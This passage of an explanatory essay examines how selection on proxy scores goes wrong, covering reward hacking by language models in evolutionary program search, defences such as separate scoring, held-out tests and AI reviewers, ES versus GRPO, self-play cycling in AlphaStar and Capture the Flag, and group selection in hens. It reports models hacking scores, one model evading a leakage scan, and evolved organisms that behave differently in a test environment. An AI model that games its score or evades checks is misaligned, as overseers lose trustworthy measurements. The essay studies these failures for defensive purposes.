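In Vesper, a program's chance of becoming a parent depends on its rank within its island. Each of the five islands holds at most five programs. Seventy percent of the time, the parent comes from the top fifth by score, which is a single program on a full island. A program that wrongly receives the top score on its island is therefore chosen as the parent there 70 percent of the time as soon as it enters the database.

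The flawed program's children inherit the flaw, take the other high ranks and displace programs without it. The remaining 30 percent of parent picks then also tend to be its descendants. Every 50 candidates, Vesper copies the leading programs to adjacent islands. If it copies at least one each time, the false score can reach all five islands within 200 candidates. From then on, real improvements hardly affect which programs become parents.

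Takeover can be even faster when the chance of selection depends on the size of the score. Without hack detection, Vesper recorded scores above ten billion on a problem where an excellent packing scores 2.6. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less exposed, because scores are capped at 100 percent of tasks solved and an agent becomes less likely to be picked again with each child it produces. But an agent's children can inherit its flaw and become parents themselves.

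A simple upper limit on the score would have ruled out the scores of ten billion. Circles that fit in a unit square without overlapping have a total area of at most 1, so the radii of 26 of them can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 when they reported their results, but in the runs without hack detection, programs with those scores could still become parents. A limit like this would rule out only absurd scores, and not a false score of 2.65, which would also have been a new record.

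### Comparing the defences

Vesper, Evo-Bench and Google's advice combine several defences:

| Defence | Vesper | Evo-Bench | Google's advice | Tested with and without? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring that candidates can't alter | Evaluation code is in the agent's workspace | Scoring runs outside the agent's workspace | Hide the scoring file and check that protected code is unchanged | No |
| Held-out tests | None | 448 tasks, after the harness is final | Test winners on new data | No |
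| Second reviewer | An agent inspects each program | A pattern scan, then an AI audit of full records | Fixed checks on code, running time and repeatability | Vesper only |
| Exclusion of flagged candidates | Barred from becoming parents | Affected trials score zero | A very low score or none | Vesper only, together with the reviewer |

Google's fixed checks are easy to run, but each covers a narrow case. Running a program twice on the same input exposes a score that depends on chance, but not an exploit that works every time. A program that finishes implausibly fast may have stored the answers in advance, but if speed is the goal, as in the sorting example, it may be the breakthrough the user wanted. Google publishes no test results for any of this advice.

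Evo-Bench has the strictest separation. The model editing the harness could read the answers to 160 practice tasks, because it needed them to diagnose failures. The harness then ran in a fresh workspace without those answers, and the scoring code stayed outside that workspace, where the model couldn't change it. Huang and colleagues report no runs without these barriers, so we don't know how many hacks the barriers prevented.

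For three models, Evo-Bench reports the final harness's score on both practice and held-out tasks, and all three scored lower on the held-out tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code's harness fell from 45.9 to 38.7, Qwen3.6-27B's from 45.4 to 39.4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 42.6 to 39.1. Kimi's harness ranked first of the three on the practice tasks and last on the held-out ones, although the held-out scores are too close to rank confidently. Kimi was the only one of the three to submit its highest-scoring version, so a larger drop would be expected from regressional error. The practice tasks may also have been slightly easier, even though the designers matched the two sets for difficulty.

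Held-out tasks don't help against a hack that works on them too. A harness with web access, for example, might find a benchmark's published answers as easily for new tasks as for old ones. Evo-Bench therefore scans the material that web searches return, and scores a trial zero if protected answers reach the model. Because a model could disguise such material, a second AI system also audits the complete records. The audit found that one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, had evaded the scan, and Huang and colleagues corrected the model's score. One in nine is a minimum, because the count misses any model that evaded both the scan and the audit. They give no error rate for either check.

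Only Vesper's reviewer has been compared with runs that lacked it. When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged about 8 percent of them in one setting and about 17 percent in another, where agents could consult earlier attempts. It flagged none when a smaller model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, wrote them. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more. Their evidence covers only two models and one task, and the reviewer was itself GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, which might miss hacks in its own programs. However, the smaller model's runs without a reviewer also produced no absurd scores, which supports their conclusion.

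In Ishibashi and colleagues' results, the reviewer didn't improve the best honest score, although they write that detection helped the stronger model. With scores above 3 excluded, the best score with the reviewer was lower in three of the four pairs of settings and equal in the other. Reviewing uses tokens that could have been used to generate more candidates. With only two runs per setting, the differences could be due to chance, but they give no evidence that the reviewer helped the search. Perhaps the best honest programs appeared before the false ones became dominant, or on other islands.

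These figures also measure only how often programs were flagged. Ishibashi and colleagues report no check of whether the flagged programs were really hacks, or how many hacks were missed. Suppose 8 percent of programs are hacks, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest programs. Out of 1,000 programs, the reviewer would catch 72 hacks, miss 8 and flag 46 honest programs, so about 39 percent of the flags would be wrong.

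Missed hacks matter more than false alarms because selection can spread them. In a run of 338 programs, the average length in Vesper's first setting, such a reviewer would miss at least one hack 93 percent of the time, and one is enough to take over parent selection. The hacks that spread are those the reviewer can't recognise. Any evaluator that learns or judges faces this problem. Dharna and colleagues cite a 2024 case from Pourcel and colleagues' quality-diversity search, where a language model labelled the candidates and the model writing them came to manipulate the labels. A designer could reserve a separate reviewer for the final winner, as a held-out test.

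## Do evolution strategies exploit rewards less than reinforcement learning?

A reviewer can catch an exploit only after a search has found it. Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies find fewer exploits than reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a language model on a score.

They compared ES with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, picking each token partly at random. The program scores the answers and turns each score r into an advantage:

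A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Gradient descent then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

Qiu and colleagues' version of ES rescales scores in the same way but applies them to random changes in the network's weights. Each perturbed copy always picks its most likely next token, so the copies' answers differ only because their weights differ.

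GRPO often includes a KL penalty, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from the original model.

### Rewarding short answers

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. They used only two training prompts, "Solve: 3 + 5 =" and a question about whether penguins can fly. Any single character earned full reward on the sum, so "7" scored as well as "8".

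They ran each setting four times and tested the models on eight other questions. The table gives averages and standard deviations for the best settings.

| Method | Nonsense answers in any run? | Reward | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | Yes | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | Yes | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | No | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
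| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | No | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | No | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | No | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when its KL penalty was weak or absent. ES never did, even though it had no KL penalty. GRPO also produced no nonsense with a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.0167, and it earned almost the same reward as the better ES setting. On this evidence, the advantage of ES is that it doesn't require a search for the right penalty.

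The averages leave out the models that hacked the reward, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Each of the first two rows includes a standard deviation, which needs at least two runs, so presumably one or two of the four runs in each row hacked. GRPO would then have two to four hacked runs out of eight, compared with none out of eight for ES. If the two methods were equally prone to hacking, the probability that all the hacked runs would be GRPO runs is 23 percent for two hacked runs and 4 percent for four.

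"Hacking" here also means visibly nonsensical output. Qiu and colleagues use KL divergence as a proxy for whether the model can still answer questions, and they don't report how often the short answers were correct.

### Does an exploit have poor neighbours?

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. One is that GRPO samples every token at random, so it is more likely to produce one that exploits the reward. Suppose the original model answers a prompt with a nonsense symbol once in a thousand tries. Over 1,000 rounds of 30 answers, the symbol would appear about 30 times even if training never encouraged it, and GRPO would reinforce it whenever it scored above the group's average. An ES copy always picks the most likely token, so it wouldn't produce the symbol until a change in the weights made the symbol most likely.

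Their other reason is that ES maximises the average score of a group of networks with similar weights, so an exploit that needs precise weights adds little to that average if the other networks score badly.

That is true of narrow exploits, but an exploit may be broad. In the earlier one-parameter example, a wide enough cloud favoured a broad, low peak over a narrow, high one. ES therefore avoids the exploit if it is the narrow peak, but picks it if it is the broad peak and honest behaviour is the narrow one, even though honest behaviour scores higher. There are many more ways to answer "3 + 5 =" with any single character than with the right one, so the exploit might well occupy the larger region. ES also found the Q\*bert bug.

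Any protection from averaging should also fade as σ shrinks. One could test the explanation by adding equal noise to the weights of two models with the same reward, one that hacks the reward and one that does not, and seeing which model's reward falls faster. Qiu and colleagues report no such test and say that the mechanisms behind the difference still need to be characterised. Later comparisons of ES and GRPO measure other things, and no independent replication of the short-answer result seems to have been published.

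### Loopholes in real rules

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared how well reinforcement learning and a different evolutionary method find loopholes in regulations. They built 72 simulated settings, 32 from real rules that regulators or companies had later amended to close loopholes. They removed the amendments and rewarded a model for the outcome of its plans, without asking it to look for loopholes. In one setting, a traveller earns points for cheap flights, and a known loophole is to book a longer journey that connects at the real destination and leave the airport there.

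The other settings contain loopholes the researchers planted, 20 in realistic institutions and 20 in fictional worlds. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes each method found with the same number of attempts.

| Method | Real rules | Planted, realistic | Planted, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (a GRPO variant) | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |

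Reinforcement learning found more of the loopholes in real rules than prompt search did, about as many of the realistic planted loopholes, and fewer of the fictional ones. A language model judged whether a plan matched a known loophole, and its judgments agreed with people's labels on 93 of 100 pairs.

These results don't test the claim about ES, because the prompt search, EvoPrompt, doesn't change the model's weights. It evolves a population of prompts by having a language model combine and rewrite them. It doesn't average over perturbed networks, so the argument about poor neighbours doesn't apply. It is also limited to what the untrained model can write, which may help explain why it fell behind on the real rules.

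The experiment suggests limits to what the KL penalty can do. In three of the real-rule settings, Liu and colleagues found that using it to keep the model close to its original behaviour barely reduced the number of loopholes the model discovered. This may be because the original model is very unlikely to produce nonsense symbols, so a small penalty is enough to discourage them, whereas it could easily have written a fluent plan for saving money on flights.

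### The baseline changes the winner

In the Countdown puzzle, a model combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Qiu and colleagues found that ES beat GRPO on this task for all seven models they tried. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same basic ES code but a different GRPO implementation, and found that GRPO beat ES for the two models both teams tested. Both teams used 30 perturbed copies for ES, and the GRPO results below all use 30 answers per prompt.

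| Model | Method | Accuracy in Qiu and colleagues, percent | Accuracy in Abdi and colleagues, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ES | 37.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ES | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 13.0 | 37.6 |

For the Qwen model, ES went from 22.5 points ahead of GRPO to 3.4 points behind. Both methods did better in the second study, but GRPO gained 41.6 points and ES only 15.7. Different test conditions may explain some of the change. Abdi and colleagues report the best validation accuracy during training, while Qiu and colleagues report accuracy on a separate test set. Abdi and colleagues also changed the number format and tried a different prompt template, which improved this model's accuracy on Countdown.

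The Llama results are easier to interpret because the two ES figures are nearly the same. GRPO's accuracy almost tripled, so the stronger baseline accounts for nearly all of the reversal. Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO by trying four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty for each model, but that was evidently not enough to reach the accuracy GRPO was capable of.

Abdi and colleagues also tested both models on three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight comparisons, including those on Countdown. They describe ES as within 3 or 4 points of GRPO, which is roughly right except for Countdown on Llama, where the gap was 22.4 points.

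*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 rounds, ES beat GRPO on all four. After 100 rounds, ES was ahead on three but trailed by 6.8 points in chemistry, so neither method is reliably more accurate.

The same doubt applies to the reward-hacking result. In one team's setup, GRPO produced nonsense at one learning rate and hardly changed the model's answers at the two lowest rates tested. A better-tuned baseline might hack the reward less, or a stronger one might hack it more.

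### Forgetting

A model can also lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues tracked the Qwen model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, while training it on Countdown. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady. After 500 rounds, ES had moved the weights roughly a thousand times as far as GRPO.

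Abdi and colleagues' GRPO had a KL penalty, which could have limited both the movement and the forgetting. Hoy and colleagues removed the penalty and still found that ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far. Their explanation is that ES wanders at random in any direction that doesn't affect the score. The rescaled scores carry no information about such a direction, but each round still adds an average of N random draws to the weights. With step size α, this shifts each parameter by a random amount with variance α²/N. Over T rounds and d parameters, the expected squared distance is

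α²Td / N

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 on a model with about 4 billion parameters. The formula predicts a distance of 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00 for ES, compared with 1.00 and 1.84 for GRPO at the same points in its training. Almost all the movement under ES is therefore noise. This drift can occur without any link to the score, unlike the leg disorders in fast-growing chickens, which seem to have come with the selected trait.

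The formula also helps reconcile the two studies. For Abdi and colleagues' settings, with 500 rounds and 1.5 billion parameters, it predicts a distance of about 79, close to the 87 in the other study. Their ratio would then be a thousand rather than a hundred mainly because their GRPO moved so little.

Hoy and colleagues also averaged the ES and GRPO weights in various proportions and tested the resulting networks on the four tasks. Accuracy did not drop sharply at any proportion, although ES and GRPO had changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions. We would expect this if most of the difference between the two sets of weights lay in directions irrelevant to those tasks.

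But these directions may affect performance on other tasks. Training on the four tasks in turn with ES lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while training with GRPO raised it to 78.3 percent. On an instruction-following test, scores rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. When ES ran for 300 rounds per task instead of 100, the model clearly lost accuracy on tasks it had learned earlier.

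Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, argue that moving the weights a long way need not cause forgetting. Across four models, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet performance on tasks outside training mostly held up. The researchers could also undo most of the small weight changes without losing much accuracy on the trained task. They attribute the forgetting in Abdi and colleagues' experiment to overfitting on a training set of only 200 examples.

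Overfitting doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In that experiment, HellaSwag accuracy fell while accuracy on new Countdown puzzles stayed high. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task and saw no overfitting in their single-task runs, but MMLU accuracy still fell when they trained on tasks in sequence. A better explanation is that a model can tolerate some random movement, but long or repeated training can move it too far. If so, it makes sense to stop ES once the score levels off. A larger population would also help, since doubling N halves the expected squared distance, though it doubles the number of trials per round.

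Larger populations are becoming more practical. Hoy and colleagues cite Sarkar and colleagues' *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) as one of two papers that made ES more efficient with low-rank methods, which build a large table of numbers from much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the simplest version needs 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. These efficiency gains don't show whether ES exploits rewards less.

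GRPO can have the side effect of narrowing the range of answers a model gives. Ba and colleagues measured this with Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct. Averaged over six tasks, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.6 percent before training, 77.0 after GRPO and 80.4 after ES, although GRPO was better when the model had only one try. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also argues that ES suits problems where a variety of solutions matters. But some of the tasks are multiple-choice, and a model that guesses at random among four options will almost certainly be right at least once in 32 tries, so a high Pass@32 isn't always a sign of better reasoning.

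### How consistent are the runs?

In the short-answer experiment, the standard deviation of the reward across runs was 0.004 to 0.008 for ES and 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO. Leaving out the hacked runs probably made GRPO look more consistent than it was, so Qiu and colleagues' case that rewards vary less across runs with ES is fairly strong for that task.

Hoy and colleagues found something similar with three random seeds. Right after training on mathematics, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 points for ES and 5.9 for GRPO. But the original model's accuracy, before any training, already varied by 0.35 points in the ES runs and 4.0 in the GRPO runs, so much of GRPO's apparent inconsistency came from how they measured accuracy.

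ES runs also became less consistent with further training. Countdown accuracy varied by 0.7 points across runs after the model trained on Countdown, but by 8.8 after it had trained on three more tasks, compared with 3.8 for GRPO. Chemistry accuracy varied by about a point across ES runs after chemistry training, but the amount that training changed the model's chemistry answers varied widely, with a KL divergence from 0.11 to 3.06. As with Lenski's bacteria, similar scores are weak evidence that two runs produced the same result.

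## What is selected when agents are scored against each other?

When agents compete, an agent's score depends on its current opponents, so it can rise or fall without any change in the agent. By contrast, a correct answer to a Countdown puzzle earns the same reward however well other models do. Designers use relative scores partly because a game's rules already define winning, so nobody has to write a formula for good play. Opponents also get harder to beat as the population improves, whereas a fixed opponent soon becomes too easy to learn from.

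### Winning every generation and getting nowhere

Suppose ten agents play rock-paper-scissors. Six always play rock, three always play paper and one always plays scissors. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and an agent's score is its average against the whole population. Paper scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, rock scores 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and scissors scores 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Selection keeps the paper agents and fills the population with copies of them.

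If a mutation now turns one copy into a scissors player, it scores 0.9, although scissors had the lowest score a generation earlier. Its descendants take over until a mutation produces rock, and rock takes over until paper returns. A graph of each new population's win rate against the previous one would stay at 100 percent. But against a fixed panel of one rock, one paper and one scissors player, every one of these populations wins one game, draws one and loses one.

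Cycling occurs when a population keeps returning to strategies it had abandoned. A related problem is over-specialisation, where agents get better at beating their current opponents but no better, or worse, at beating others.

The usual way to summarise such contests is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If two players have ratings a and b, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400))

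In the Elo rating system, a lead of 200 points predicts a 76 percent chance of winning. Because each agent has only one rating, Elo can't represent a cycle. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even game between any two of them, although one always wins.

Win rates can also hide progress. If all the sprinters in a population get faster at the same rate, each still wins about half of their races. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself. Over 40 days, it found the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Professionals now study these new openings, which is outside evidence that the program was improving and not just cycling.

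### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together on a version of Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to capture the other's flag by carrying it back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to the start. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw the screen and the game points, and the maps varied from game to game.

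For each game, the program picked one agent at random and then three others, favouring those of similar skill. The weight of each possible co-player was proportional to

exp(−(p − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6

where p is the estimated chance that the chosen agent would beat it. An evenly matched agent was therefore about seven times as likely to join as one that the chosen agent would beat five times in six. The program then split the four into teams at random, so partners kept changing.

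Winning or losing gives an agent only one reward signal after 4,500 actions. An agent that played only against itself and received only this reward learned nothing. The population's agents therefore also had inner rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the flag or being tagged. Each agent started with random values for these events, and reinforcement learning trained it to maximise its own total inner reward.

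PBT adjusted these values to raise the win rate. It compared pairs of agents by estimating the result of a match between two copies of one and two copies of the other. The losing agent copied the winner's network, settings and inner rewards, and each copied value then had a 5 percent chance of changing by 20 percent. The inner rewards are proxies for winning, but an agent that learned from its rewards to pick up flags and never bring them home would lose games and probably be overwritten. The evolved reward for picking up the flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled.

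The researchers also had pairs of identical agents fetch flags with no opponents on the map, to see what each part of the method added. This test can't reward cycling because the score doesn't depend on an opponent's strategy.

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, with Quake's own points as the reward | 9 |
| Population and PBT, with Quake's own points | 14 |
| Population and PBT, with evolved inner rewards | 23 |
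| The same, with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

The rise from 14 to 23 is the clearest evidence for the evolved rewards. The rise from 9 to 14 is harder to interpret because the agents met more varied partners and opponents while PBT also tuned their settings and copied the better networks. The largest gain, from 23 to 37, came from the network's design, not from selection.

*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports a tournament with 40 people who had experience of such games. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Some of the agents' lead came from speed and aim. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds and hit 80 percent of the time, compared with 559 milliseconds and 48 percent for people. The researchers then trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late.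 Strong human players still won only 21 percent of their games against these agents, so fast reactions don't explain most of the lead.

### AlphaStar's league

By 2019 DeepMind had extended the idea to the war game StarCraft II, where many strategies beat one another in cycles. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaStar, which trained in a league of 12 learning agents. The agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves as opponents, and the league produced almost 900 players in 44 days. The learning agents had three roles:

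- The three main agents, one for each of the game's races, were the ones the designers wanted. They played 35 percent of their games against current agents and most of the rest against past players.
- Three main exploiters trained to beat the main agents and nothing else.
- Six league exploiters trained against all past players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The exploiters could be over-specialised. A trick that beats the main agents but loses to everyone else is useless as a final product, but it still helps in training because the main agents have to learn to stop it. Each time main exploiters added a copy to the league, they restarted from a network that imitated human play, and league exploiters sometimes did the same. Restarting gave the exploiters a chance to find different tricks.

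An exploit is rare among hundreds of past players, so a main agent that picked opponents evenly could almost ignore it. The league instead picked past opponent B for agent A with a probability proportional to

(1 − P[A beats B])ᵏ

Suppose k is 2 and A beats three past players 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so A meets the hardest opponent in 76 percent of these games and the easiest in about 1 percent.

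Vinyals and colleagues tested the roles in a smaller setup with one map and one race. A league of main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. On their scale, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about three games in four. The test may slightly overstate the full league's advantage, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from an earlier full run, and only the full league had trained against that kind of player.

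The main agents also seem to have avoided most of the cycling. The researchers counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Main agents were a quarter of the learners, so if every learner had added the same number of copies to the league, about 1 in 64 of all possible trios would consist only of main agents. Such trios made up about 1 in 15,000 of the cycles.

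In anonymous online games against people, the final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of rated players with each race. Much of that strength came from human games, which the agents imitated before they played each other. In the smaller setup, removing all human data lowered the rating from 1,540 to 149, while imitation alone gave a rating of 936.

### Programs that language models write

More recent work applies the same ideas to programs. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) list several systems from 2025, including language models that write programs that play checkers and a pursuit game, and self-driving policies that learned through self-play. Their own system evolves programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other by overwriting code.

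The score is relative by design. If two warriors survive to the end, each gets 1. If one crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini writes and edits warriors, and a MAP-Elites grid keeps the best of each kind. The round's champion joins a list of frozen opponents, and the next round's warriors have to beat every opponent on it.

Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds against each of 294 human-written warriors, and the evolved warriors were clearly over-specialised. For 96.3 percent of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw, but the average evolved warrior could do so against only 27.9 percent of them.

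They then ran many rounds from 96 different starting warriors. They measured generality as the share of 317 human-designed warriors that a champion beat or tied in one-on-one matches, without further training. Generality rose over the rounds, even when each round used only the latest champion as an opponent, so a relative score led to progress on an outside test.

Independent runs converged in behaviour but not in code. The researchers compared behaviour using each champion's scores against all 317 human-written warriors, and these scores became more alike across runs as the rounds went on. They compared code by using a language-processing model to turn each program's text into a list of numbers, and the variation in these lists between runs stayed about the same.

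The convergence in behaviour was weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and on the fitted curve complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. "Behaviour" here means results, so two champions could get the same scores with different tactics. Some convergence is unavoidable if champions become good enough, because programs that beat nearly every opponent must have nearly the same results. All the runs used the same language model, whose tendencies could have made the programs more alike, but then the code should probably have converged too.

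### Hens, cages and the unit of selection

A score can also depend on an agent's companions. Suppose a hen normally lays 200 eggs a year. She lays 40 more if she is aggressive, because she gets more than her share of the food, and 30 fewer for each aggressive cagemate.

| Cage of four | Eggs per aggressive hen | Eggs per peaceful hen | Cage average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aggressive hens | – | 200 | 200 |
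| Two aggressive hens | 210 | 140 | 175 |
| Four aggressive hens | 150 | – | 150 |

A breeder who keeps the two best layers picks the mixed cage's aggressive hens, which laid 210 eggs each. If their daughters are equally aggressive, they fill the next generation's cages and lay 150 eggs each, fewer than the old flock's average of 175. A breeder who keeps the best cage gets 200 eggs per hen. The count of 210 was accurate, but it depended partly on peaceful cagemates that the next generation doesn't have, just as scissors' score of 0.9 depended on a population of paper.

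In an experiment that began in 1982, William Muir selected whole cages of hens. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that he housed each father's daughters together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237.

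Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, and the laying rate rose from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hen-days. At the old laying rate, a hen that lived 348 days would have produced about 181 eggs.

The USDA Agricultural Research Service describes a very different effect of selection on individual output in a commercial line of hens. Over more than 20 years, breeding greatly increased egg production, but deaths from aggression and cannibalism among birds with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold. Muir told The Western Producer, a farming newspaper, that if a hen produces more by fighting for a larger share, selecting her can lower the flock's output.

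These are separate lines of birds, so the contrast isn't a controlled comparison of the two rules. Muir's unselected control birds lived in single cages, where 9.1 percent died in a year, so they don't show how much mortality in the shared cages would have changed without selection. Still, better management seems unlikely to explain all of a fall as large as 68 to 8.8 percent in four generations.

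Housing families together also matters because sisters share many genes, so a cage's good performance is fairly strong evidence about each bird in it. In a cage of unrelated hens, an aggressive bird could reach the next generation because its cagemates were peaceful and productive.

### Team and individual rewards in trained agents

Training the Capture the Flag agents involved the same choice of what to score. Quake's points give a player 6 for capturing the flag and 5 when a teammate captures it. For defence, they give 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying the flag and 1 for returning a dropped flag, but a player loses nothing when the opponents score. PBT selected rewards by whether the team won, and the evolved rewards included a penalty for enemy captures. Agents with evolved rewards fetched more flags together than agents with Quake's points, even though no one was attacking.

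This suggests using a team score for selection and individual rewards for learning. The designer cares about the team's result, but that result carries too little information to train an agent action by action. However, Jaderberg and colleagues didn't run a comparison like the one with hens, with one population selected on team wins and another on each agent's own captures, so it is unclear how much the team score contributed.

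A team score can also reward an agent that contributes little while its partner does the work. Assigning partners at random reduces this problem, because such an agent lowers the results of every team it joins. But the ratings treat a team's skill as the sum of its members' skills, so two specialists that play well only with each other, such as an attacker and a defender, would get too little credit.

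### Past opponents, outside tests and exploiters

Keeping past opponents directly counters cycling, since a new strategy must also beat the ones it replaced. When Kumar and colleagues increased the number of past champions in each round from one to ten, they found 77 percent fewer cycles.

An ordinary rating may not show the benefit of training against past versions. In AlphaStar's smaller setup, agents that played only their current selves reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for agents that also played past versions. But Vinyals and colleagues also measured each agent's win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat. That win rate averaged 46 percent for pure self-play and about 70 percent when agents also played past versions. Agents that played only past versions, chosen with equal probability, reached a rating of 1,143, because they spent many games on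 opponents they already beat almost every time.

Training against past opponents can't prepare an agent for a strategy the population has never found. A fixed outside test can reveal this gap, as the 317 human warriors did. But it does so only for the strategies in the test and, like any held-out score, only while nobody selects on it. AlphaStar's online games were a demanding outside test, but its opponents didn't know whom they were playing and couldn't study AlphaStar over many games. Vinyals and colleagues say the results don't directly measure how easy AlphaStar is to exploit in repeated play.

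Two professional game testers studied the Capture the Flag agents on one complex map. They recorded the agents' preferred routes and planned captures that avoided those routes, and after six hours they won consistently. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25 percent of the time. The agents still kept to preferred routes after about 450,000 training games, perhaps because no opponent in the population had learned to exploit this habit.

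AlphaStar's exploiters automate what the testers did, but this takes a lot of compute, since exploiters made up nine of the league's 12 learning agents. The main exploiters did worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The remaining weaknesses may instead have been too hard to find before an exploiter's next restart. The exploiters also began from human play and were penalized for departing from it, so the league probably tested the main agents less thoroughly against strategies that people don't use.

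## How will selected agents behave outside the conditions of selection?

AlphaStar's league could prepare its agents only for strategies that appeared in it. Every score has a similar limit, because it measures only what a system does in the trials. Two systems that behave identically in the trials get the same score, even if one of them would fail everywhere else. Many different systems can fit the same score equally well, so the score doesn't determine which of them the search produces, a problem called underdetermination.

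Suppose a controller reads ten on/off sensors and answers yes or no. The sensors have 1,024 possible combinations, and the trials cover 1,000 of them. A controller that gets all 1,000 right could give either answer in each of the other 24 cases, so 2²⁴ rules, or about 16.8 million, share the perfect score. Only one of them is also right in all 24 remaining cases. Some of these rules are far more likely to be selected than others because the encoding produces them more often, but the designer probably didn't choose the encoding with those 24 cases in mind.

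### A chip and a test chamber

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a chip whose wiring can be changed by software. According to Lehman and colleagues, the circuit had to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperatures in the lab, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. It also performed worse when Thompson switched off parts that had no connection to the main circuit, apparently because those parts had been affecting the rest through subtle electromagnetic coupling.

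Thompson's score did not reward this dependence. Every candidate ran on the same chip in the same room, so a circuit that needed that chip scored as well as one that would run on any. A solution can come to depend on anything that stays constant during scoring. Scoring each candidate on several chips at several temperatures would have penalised this circuit, but designers can vary only the conditions they think of.

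Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates without letting them evolve faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his program paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose, because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test environment's fixed inputs.

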